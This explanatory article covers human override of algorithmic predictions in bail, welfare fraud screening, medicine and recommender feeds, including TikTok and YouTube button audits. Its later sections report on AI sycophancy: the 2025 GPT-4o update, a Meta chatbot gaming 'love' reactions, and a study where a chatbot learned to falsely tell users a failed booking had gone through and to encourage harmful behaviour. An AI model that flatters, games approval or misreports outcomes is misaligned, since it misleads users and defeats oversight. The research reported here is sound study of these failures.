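# Human override of algorithmic predictions in consequential decisions

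## What does it mean to correct or override a prediction?

Human override of an algorithmic prediction occurs when a person with authority over a case departs from what a computer model recommends. For example, a judge may release a defendant whom a scoring tool rates as likely to miss court, or a benefits officer may pay a claimant whom a fraud model has flagged. Courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use such models, which need not be sophisticated. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, found that most of the tools in use appear to use older statistical formulas rather than machine learning.

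People also correct predictions in everyday life, by pressing thumbs-down under a song or "not interested" under a video. Like a judge's override, this rejects a model's output, but the two differ in who may do it, when, and what changes afterwards.

### From a score to a decision

A prediction is an estimate of something unknown about a case, based on facts already on file. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), non-binding guidance on which software the EU's AI Act covers, give almost the same definition. The estimate is usually a probability or a number on a short scale. When it concerns a bad outcome and goes to someone who must decide about the person, it is a risk score.

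A recommendation is a suggested action, such as showing a film, interviewing a candidate or refusing a claim. To turn a probability into a recommendation, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system starts to suggest the action. The decision is what then happens to the case. Often a person decides whether to follow the recommendation, but the European Commission notes that a recommendation a system applies automatically has become a decision.

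Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use notation to separate these steps. The tool computes $\widehat{Y}_M = f(X)$ from recorded facts $X$, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge forms a separate estimate, $\widehat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ is private information (case facts available to the judge but not the tool) and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as the effect of fatigue or a defendant's manner. The decision, $D$, is separate from both estimates. A judge may agree entirely with the tool about the risk and still decide differently because deterrence or retribution also matters in court, so an override does not necessarily mean that the prediction was wrong.

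Where the threshold sits depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that acting in a case that needed it brings a benefit $B$, and acting in a case that did not need it does a harm $H$. With probability $p$ that the case needs it, acting is worthwhile when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)H$, which puts the threshold at

$$t = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, or treating the benefit of a necessary operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. When the researchers' clinical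 colleagues in different countries discussed what threshold they could accept, their answers ranged from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would therefore get advanced surgery under the lower thresholds and conservative surgery under the higher ones, even if the clinicians agreed about her risk.

In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer derived the optimal threshold for cases where the probabilities and the patient's preferences are known. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), people have generally not chosen thresholds on that basis. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) points out that the choice of threshold also affects fairness, because a decision rule using the same model may be fair at one threshold and unfair at another.

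The gap between score and decision is unusually visible in American bail practice because local officials write down the step between them. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which gives a defendant separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and new criminal activity. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for jurisdictions that adopt the tool, states that the scores alone are not instructions to release or detain anyone. Each jurisdiction draws up its own grid, which matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision.

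The grids differ a good deal. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a defendant with a failure-to-appear score of 4 lands somewhere between risk level 2 and risk level 5, the highest. The Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California, puts a defendant with that score on the lowest of three release levels in three cells out of five. (Both grids are undated, and a "level" may not involve the same conditions in the two places, so the comparison is rough.)

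### Four ways to correct a score of 0.62

Dana, an invented claimant, asks a benefits agency for an advance on her first payment. She has changed address twice in four months and opened a new bank account last week. The agency's model outputs a fraud probability of 0.62. The agency has set its threshold at 0.50, so the system recommends refusal.

The formula above gives a threshold of 0.50 only when refusing an honest claimant is exactly as bad as paying a fraudulent one. If the agency thought the wrongful refusal was twice as bad, the threshold would be 0.67 and Dana would get her money with the same score. If the model is also well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match what happens, then about 62 of every hundred claimants with Dana's score are fraudulent and 38 are honest, and the agency cannot tell from the score which group she belongs to.

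People can correct the output in four ways:

| Correction | Who acts | When | Changes this case? | Changes later cases? | Changes the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The person using the output | After seeing it | Rarely | Perhaps, for the same user | If the operator trains on ratings |
| Override | An official with authority over the case | Normally before the decision takes effect | Yes | No | Only if the result enters later training data |
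| Appeal | The affected person asks, a reviewer decides | After the decision | If it succeeds | Only if the agency changes its practice | Not by itself |
| Change or withdrawal of the model | The organisation that runs it | At any time, often after monitoring or complaints | Only if the organisation reopens it | Yes | Yes |

The officer's screen has a thumbs-down button beside each flag, and the officer uses it to rate Dana's. The rating goes to whoever maintains the software and does not change her application. On a video service, the viewer who presses the button is also the person whose taste the model was predicting, and the rating may affect the next suggestions. Here the officer rates a prediction about Dana, who never sees the score.

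The officer can instead override the recommendation. Dana's file contains a letter from a women's refuge that explains both the moves and the new account, but the model has no field for such a letter. The officer pays Dana the advance that same day. Her score is still 0.62, and another claimant with the same recorded history will get the same score and recommendation.

Even without the letter, an officer could accept the 62% and still pay, judging that leaving a possibly honest person with no money for weeks is worse than losing one advance. That officer rejects the agency's threshold rather than the prediction. If the log records only "override", anyone who later tries to learn from it can't tell which of the two the officer rejected.

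Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar system to screen requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, a model outputs a probability of fraud and the system refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee does not see the risk rating or learn that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in control cases, and staff find fraud risk around three times as often among the model's referrals as in a random sample.

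An employee who approves one of those referrals departs from the model without knowing it. This is closer to an independent second opinion than to an override in the usual sense, and not knowing the model's prediction removes any pressure to defer to it. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. That figure alone is not enough to calculate an override rate, the share of a model's recommendations that people depart from. The calculation also requires the number of requests the model referred, and the DWP withholds its figures on the scale of use.

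An employee's decision on an advance request may still influence later versions of the DWP's model, because the department trains it on the outcomes of past requests.

Now suppose Dana's officer had followed the recommendation and refused. Dana can appeal, which means asking for the decision to be looked at again. She has to know that she can, and she has to manage without the money while she waits. If the reviewer accepts the refuge's letter, the agency pays her, late, and the model carries on as before. At the DWP there is no separate appeal route for the model: a claimant appeals against the employee's decision like any other, so an appeal may run its whole course without anyone mentioning a score. (A refused claimant may also simply request an advance again, and the refusal does not settle the underlying benefit claim.)

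Finally, the agency can change the model or stop using it. Suppose it finds that the model flags too many people who have recently moved, and raises the threshold to 0.65 as a quick fix. If Dana applies again, she gets her advance with no officer involved. So does everyone else who scores between 0.50 and 0.65, and if the model is calibrated, most of them are fraudulent. An officer with the right letter can pick out a single honest claimant from the hundred who score 0.62, but a new threshold clears all of them. Retraining on better data might separate the honest claimants from the fraudulent ones, if the data contain something that distinguishes them. With either change, Dana's first refusal stands unless the agency reopens it.

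Amsterdam built a model, Slimme Check ("Smart Check"), to select welfare applications for investigation, tried changing it, and then withdrew it. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, applications scoring above 0.56 were sent for investigation rather than automatically rejected, and an employee checked each label. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a first test, without consequences for applicants, in which people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. The city reweighted its training data, and the gap nearly closed. But in a live pilot in the summer of 2023, Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

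Lighthouse Reports also judged the threshold too low for real use. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff working without the model had flagged only about 7% of people. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

The city's project overview on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable to the model. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. There is some reason to prefer the Lighthouse Reports account, because it used group-by-group counts that the city produced at Lighthouse's request. However, the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran them. On either account, correcting the model for one group did not settle whether it treated other groups fairly.

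### Predictions of preference and consequential decisions

When a video service predicts what a viewer will like, the viewer is the best judge of whether the prediction was right. A fraud model, however, predicts whether a claim is fraudulent. A claimant's dislike of her score is not evidence either way, since honest and dishonest claimants would both object to it.

The stakes usually differ as well. A consequential decision, such as one about detention, medical care, credit, work or benefits, has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. UK data protection law has nearly the same category, the "significant decision". The regulator, the ICO, gives examples in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. A video-on-demand service that chooses recommendations from someone's viewing history makes decisions about that person with no meaningful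 human involvement, but the ICO considers that this typically doesn't have a significant effect. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is also fully automated, but it counts as significant because of its effect on the applicant. The ICO treats an automatic benefit award as significant both because it has a legal effect and because it can determine whether a person can afford a home.

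An agency might argue that a person made the decision because a person chose the 0.50. The ICO accepts a version of that argument for simple rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, software that rejects other cards is only applying the shop's decision. The argument doesn't extend to a lettings platform that weighs a person's rental history, payment behaviour and landlords' ratings before allowing or blocking a lease, because that system evaluates the person, as does the one that scored Dana.

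The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) closed its consultation on this draft guidance on 29 May 2026. A new body, the Information Commission, has since taken over the ICO's functions, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced on 30 September. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming.

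Systems that predict preferences often make only low-stakes decisions, but in the ICO's harder examples the stakes are higher. One is a feed that nudges teenagers towards unhealthy eating, using profiles to identify those most susceptible. Another is an online game that profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing; the ICO thinks this is likely to count as a significant effect. Technically, both systems do much the same as the video service. A bank's automatic freeze on an account over suspected fraud is borderline for a different reason, because it may be trivial for one customer and serious for another whose rent is due.

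The ICO advises organisations that make decisions at scale to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify who will be significantly affected. Read strictly, this advice could bring an entire feed under the rules because of its teenage users, although the regulator does not go that far in its own video example. In such a feed, the prediction that a teenager wants to watch the next video may be accurate, and the harm comes from showing it. A rating of how much the teenager enjoyed the video would not detect that harm.

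## What do ratings and "not interested" buttons change?

When a viewer presses thumbs-down, a recommender (the software that chooses what to show each user) can adjust the numbers it uses to predict that viewer's taste. One press usually changes them only a little, and what the viewer watches next changes them again.

### One thumbs-down, step by step

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, called a vector. One position in the list might loosely correspond to how much a video is about cooking and another to how fast-paced it is, though the positions have no labels. The system predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results.

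Suppose a viewer's vector is $u = (1.0, 0.5)$ and a cooking video's is $v = (0.8, 0.4)$. The predicted score is

$$\hat{r} = u \cdot v = 1.0 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.0$$

On a scale where 1 means thumbs-up and −1 means thumbs-down, the model predicts a clear thumbs-up. The viewer presses thumbs-down, so the rating is $r = -1$ and the error, $r - \hat{r}$, is −2. A common training rule then moves the user's vector by a fraction of the error, along the direction of the item's vector:

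$$u' = u + \eta\,(r - \hat{r})\,v = (1.0, 0.5) + 0.1 \times (-2) \times (0.8, 0.4) = (0.84, 0.42)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which limits how much one rating can change the viewer's vector. The item's vector stays fixed. The new prediction is $0.84 \times 0.8 + 0.42 \times 0.4 = 0.84$. Although the viewer rejected the video outright, the model still predicts that she will like it nearly as much as before.

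Small steps make sense because she may have pressed the wrong button, or disliked the presenter rather than the cooking, and a large step would discard what the system had inferred from her earlier activity. But they also mean that she has to repeat herself. Each further thumbs-down on the same video closes 8% of the remaining gap between the prediction and −1, so it takes nine presses in all to bring the prediction below zero.

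The rating also affects predictions for videos she has never seen. The prediction for a similar video with the vector $(0.7, 0.5)$ falls from 0.95 to about 0.80, while the prediction for a less similar one, $(-0.2, 0.9)$, falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The order of her recommendations doesn't change. Her original vector was exactly 1.25 times the rated video's, so the update shrinks it by 16% without changing its direction, and every prediction shrinks by the same 16%. If her vector hadn't been a multiple of the video's, the order could have changed. Either way, a service can hide the rejected video with a separate rule.

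If the system updates the item as well, by the same rule, the video's vector becomes $(0.6, 0.3)$ and its predicted score drops by a quarter for every other user. One person's rating then changes what strangers see, much as thumbs-up data can when developers use them to train chatbots. (A popular video has so many ratings that a single one would matter far less than it does here.)

### Watching and skipping count too

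Recommenders use explicit signals, such as ratings, and implicit signals, such as watch time, which are far more plentiful. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of 2022 data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. About 29% of users gave negative feedback on at least one video. Within that group, the median user watched 4,623 videos, and more than 95% of users flagged fewer than one video in a hundred.

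Suppose the viewer in the worked example then watches similar cooking videos to the end, and the system treats each full viewing as a rating of 1. If those videos have the same vector as the first, 25 viewings raise the prediction from 0.84 back to 0.98. Each viewing changes the prediction much less than the thumbs-down did, but a heavy user could watch 25 short videos in one sitting.

Implicit signals can also outweigh a rating when the system ranks the videos. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, explain, modern recommenders typically score an item $i$ for a user $u$ with a weighted sum of several predictions:

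$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i)$$

Each $f_k$ predicts one kind of response, such as a like or a comment, and $w_k$ is its weight. Platforms typically choose the weights by experimenting on their users. Suppose a service gives a weight of 0.2 to the predicted rating and 0.8 to the predicted share of the video watched. If that share is 0.9 for the rejected cooking video, the thumbs-down lowers its score from 0.92 to about 0.89. Another video with a perfect predicted rating but a predicted watch share of 0.6 scores 0.68. The cooking video would still rank higher even if its predicted rating fell to zero.

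De Toni and colleagues found that Kuaishou users watched about as much of the videos they flagged with negative feedback as of those they didn't. About 8% of the users who gave negative feedback later saw a flagged video again.

Explicit and implicit signals are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many of them deliberately skipped or clicked on posts to steer the feed, sometimes to get more variety. A skip alone doesn't show whether the person was bored or was trying to change the feed.

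### YouTube's buttons in 2022

YouTube does not disclose how its recommender weighs each button, so outsiders have tested them experimentally. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports the best-known experiment, which was run for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined what the button sent to YouTube: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the control group, the button sent nothing.

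The analysis covered 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. That number somewhat overstates the evidence on the buttons. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which describes the methods, shows that only 6,147 of the volunteers rejected any videos, about five each.

To identify unwanted recommendations, Mozilla paired each video a volunteer rejected with the videos that YouTube later recommended to that volunteer. Research assistants, rather than the volunteers, judged whether the two videos were too similar. The 24 assistants classified 44,434 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the rest. In one bad pair, a clip about a grandmother who ate cookie dough was followed a week later by one about a father who ate silica gel.

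Mozilla reported that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with the control group. Removing videos from watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

The percentages are relative. Tubefilter (2022) gave the underlying rates: 39% of judged pairs were bad in the control group, 35% after a "dislike" or "not interested", and 28% after removal from history. Tubefilter described these as shares of participants, but Mozilla's measure counts pairs. The 39% is far above what an ordinary user would see, because the assistants mostly judged pairs that Mozilla had selected with its model. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the control group's rate across all pairs at about 2.3%.

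A YouTube spokesperson disputed Mozilla's standard, telling Gizmodo that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Mozilla conceded that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic permanently, and that some volunteers may have kept watching similar videos.

A second experiment from the same year got much better results from the "not interested" button. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic. Pressing "not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage removed 88% of it there on average. None of the methods tested significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside a playing video.

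The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues used accounts to reject one topic repeatedly without watching anything, whereas Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button a few times and kept using YouTube. The worked example suggests that the effect would differ greatly between those two situations. The studies also measured different things, so the 88% and the 11% aren't directly comparable. Neither figure applies to people who don't know the "not interested" button exists, who made up 44% of the US adults in Liu and colleagues' survey.

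### The 2026 audit of TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the "not interested" button from the effect of skipping. The researchers controlled accounts in the TikTok app on emulated phones. They cloned an account by recording the data it sent to TikTok about its viewing and replaying that data from new accounts. Because the clones started with the same history, the researchers could trace later differences between their feeds to what each account did next.

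The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic and three phases of 200 videos in each run:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. Four clones of that account signalled disinterest. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each on-topic video and then marked it "Not Interested".
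3. One account from each pair carried on as before. The other went back to watching videos on the topic.

The feeds adapted quickly in the first phase. On-topic videos made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts that had shown interest in cooking, 44.5% for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that had shown no interest, the feed was 8.5% cooking, 1.5% sports betting, and 1.5% fitness.

A preliminary test on cooking videos gives the clearest measure of the button's effect. Over 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. Compared with continued watching, the button cut the topic's share by 84% and skipping cut it by 48%, even though the accounts that used the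 button had first watched the videos they rejected. On TikTok, at least, pressing the button can override the signal sent by watching the video.

In the main experiment the advantage was less consistent, and unwanted topics often came back:

| Topic | Runs where "Not Interested" beat skipping | Runs where the topic returned after skipping | Runs where it returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
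| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Returned" means that an account that resumed watching the topic was shown significantly more of it than its twin, which was still signalling disinterest. The paper's abstract suggests that the topic comes back once an account stops expressing disinterest, but every account that stopped also started watching the topic again. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when someone stops pressing the button but doesn't go back to watching the topic.

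Real users would probably see weaker effects from the button, because few are as persistent as a script. But the test accounts never took up a new interest that might have helped displace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that they tested TikTok at only one point in time.

### Asking for a different feed in words

Since late 2025, Meta has added controls that let people say what they want instead of reacting to one video at a time. On Threads, a user can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) states that the request adjusts the user's feed for three days, and that other people can apply it to their own feeds by reposting it. Users can also cancel a request early, according to Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*.

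In June 2026, Threads added Your Algo, which keeps requests private and lets users choose whether they last one, three or seven days. *Social media's next evolution*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News, also describes Instagram's Your Algorithm, which shows users the topics Instagram has inferred they care about and lets them edit the list. It started with Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that the tool does not let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

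Meta's system behind the Instagram tool stores each user edit separately from the model's own inferences and gives it precedence until the user changes it (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026, *CLEAR*). If a user removes "reality TV" from the list, later viewing does not put it back, whereas the thumbs-down in the worked example changed a number slightly and later viewing could reverse the change.

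Guo and colleagues, who work at Meta, report that on the day users added new interests, Instagram showed them a matching video for an average of 79.6% of those interests. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. When the researchers switched off all special handling of requests for a random group of users, same-day delivery fell by 33.5 percentage points, which is a better measure of the requests' effect. For removed topics, they found that adding an extra filter to the one already in use cut reappearances by 11.8% on the same day and by 24% at 28 days, so the existing filter had been letting some removed topics through.

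These are a company's measurements of its own product, and Meta's announcement of Dear Algo contains no measurements. The TikTok audit tested a button rather than written requests. Academic researchers have studied written requests mostly on systems they could build or run themselves. Carroll and colleagues added a term for the user's request to the weighted sum above and tried the result with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. The users felt more in control and were more satisfied, and their engagement did not fall. *PILOT* (2025) describes two studies of a feed-building tool on the social network Bluesky, in which people needed more expressive controls and also a way to see what the system had recorded and check that it had worked. Zhou and Joachims (2026), in *SteerEval*, considered it still unclear whether recommenders based on written profiles can follow such instructions. None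 of this shows how well the controls on Threads or Instagram work.

### When stated wishes and behaviour conflict

A viewer has special authority over predictions about her own taste because the service has no outside fact to check her judgment against. If she misjudges her taste, the consequences fall mostly on her, and she can change her mind later.

A user's behaviour is the nearest thing to evidence against her stated interests, and it often conflicts with them. Guo and colleagues compared videos that matched Instagram users' stated interests with other videos recommended to the same people. Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the rest, but they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and were slightly more likely to skip them within three seconds. Whether the requests improved the feed therefore depends on whether it is judged by likes or by viewing time. The comparison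 was not randomised, so the videos may have differed in other ways.

Viewing time may be a poor guide to what users want. In 41% of cases where Instagram users rejected an interest the system had inferred, the reason was that they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it. Carroll and colleagues argue that written requests can express aspirations that a viewing history misses, for example when someone would like to see long history documentaries but hasn't been watching any.

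People put only a small part of what they want into words, so a service that relied on requests alone would have to guess the rest. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often fail to foresee edge cases when they describe the feed they want, and presents an interview designed to help them work it out.

The hardest conflicts are between what a person wanted last month and what she wants now. Kaplan and colleagues call the return of a topic a "relapse", which gives priority to the earlier wish. That seems right for someone who marked betting videos "Not Interested" because he was trying to stop gambling, but wrong for someone who got tired of recipes in January and felt like cooking again in March. Both may send TikTok the same signals, by pressing the button and later watching videos on the topic to the end, so a rule that protects the first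 person would frustrate the second.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users set how much weight it gives their requests. The gambler could choose a high weight and the cook a low one. But the gambler could turn the weight down again on a bad evening. If the platform made that difficult, it would be overruling what he was asking for at the time.

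## Why do ratings fail to correct consequential predictions?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release because the model agreed with users too readily. Some of those users wanted advice, and people who ask for advice usually can't tell immediately whether it is correct.

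### The GPT-4o update

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, much as a video platform weighs predicted likes against watch time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on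 impulse.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the launch generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the ratings and usage of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. But a test based on user ratings is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to win users' approval. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as wrong.

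The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then committed to blocking future launches if the model behaves badly, even when A/B tests look good.

It is uncertain how much of this the ratings caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and never reported a test of the ratings alone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but in the later one it said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. The case supports the narrow lesson that a rating records how an answer struck the user at the time, not whether it was correct. The user may have asked because she didn't know the facts needed to judge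 that.

### Approval and correctness in later research

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that better isolated the effect of user approval. It compared three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to a predicted "love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about 0.1% of messages. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its score for helpfulness, from a model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%. It also learned to say "bye" more often, because messages containing the word were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart in the training data. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye to people who were still talking.

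People can also give high ratings to advice that makes them overconfident. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated its answers higher, by about 9% according to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers did not establish who was at fault in these conflicts. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves as someone whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong, and the effects on their judgment were larger.

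*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of its chatbot Claude had rated. An automated classifier picked out those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and so did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had taken actions or adopted value judgments from the chatbot that were not their own, and many of those users voiced regret. Users therefore seem to have given harmful conversations low ratings mainly when they had noticed the harm. The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

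Ratings are not the only source of flattery and may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But much of the earlier training text came from other companies' models, which had learned from preferences, so preferences may have had some indirect influence on the earlier scores.

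The choice of raters also matters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28% of pairs and less agreeable in 20%, with the rest tied. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap grew from about 9 points to 23. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and questions more carefully, but it is harder to find anyone who could usefully rate a risk score.

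### What the rater knows and wants

A benefits officer who sees a fraud flag on an application can judge whether the flag seems plausible, but doesn't know whether the applicant is committing fraud. A thumbs-down therefore records only that one person found the flag implausible.

A rater who can't see what happened is also easy to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. A real customer would find out only after the good rating was in the training data. In a separate experiment with simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot learned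 to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it, even when they were only 2% of the total. The users were models following a script, so the results show that such training can go wrong, but not how often it does.

Dana would know whether her claim is honest, but she has a stake in the answer, so her thumbs-down wouldn't be reliable evidence. The officer may have a stake too. If managers trace every fraudulent payment to the person who approved it but don't notice wrongful refusals, officers have a reason to rate even weak flags as useful.

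Feedback on consequential predictions also arrives slowly. The TikTok test accounts changed their feeds within 200 videos, which a person might watch in an evening. A court that wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend gets one answer per person, months or years later. By then the court may have replaced the model, and the person who could have rated the prediction may have forgotten the case.

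An organisation can avoid some of these problems by ignoring opinions and checking predictions against what happened, but it often doesn't have the good records this requires.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but they mostly have records of arrests and convictions. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, many crimes go unreported, and the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with local police resources.

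Suppose 30% of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, but police catch half of the reoffenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. The recorded reoffending rates will be 15% and 7.5%, so a model trained on these records will rate people from the first district as twice as risky. Checking the model against new arrests won't expose the error, because the same policing produces those arrests and the model will look well calibrated in both districts.

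Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict failure to appear in court, because that outcome depends less on how hard the police are looking. Failure to appear is therefore a better test of a model, though it is a poor measure of the danger to the public that a judge may be worried about.

### Selective labels

Even an accurate record may cover only some of the cases. Suppose a tool scores 100 defendants as high-risk. Judges detain 80 of them and release 20, and 5 of those 20 reoffend. The observed reoffending rate is 25%, but it describes only the people whom judges chose to release. If $q$ is the share of detained defendants who would have reoffended if released, the true rate for the whole group is

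$$\frac{5 + 80q}{100}$$

If the detained defendants would have reoffended at the same rate as the released ones, $q$ and the true rate are both 25%. If 60% of the detained defendants would have reoffended, the true rate is 53%. The records are identical in both cases. With no assumption about the detained defendants, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. If the court's policy is to detain people whose risk exceeds 50%, the tool's recommendation to detain this group is right if the true rate is 53% and wrong if it is 25%.

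Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get a recorded outcome, or label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that predict acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had studied a related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they decide to test. If they test women with chest pain less often than men, for example, more heart attacks in women go unrecorded. A model trained on those records may underestimate women's risk, and its low scores may then discourage doctors from testing them.

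If released, detained defendants might reoffend at a different rate from released defendants with the same score, because judges see things that aren't in the tool's data. Some researchers have nonetheless assumed that the two rates are equal, which in the example means using 25% for the detained group. If judges release the defendants who have a stable home and a relative in the courtroom, and those facts lower the risk of reoffending, the detained group is riskier than the released one and 25% is too low. If judges are reacting to irrelevant details such as a defendant's manner, 25% could be about right.

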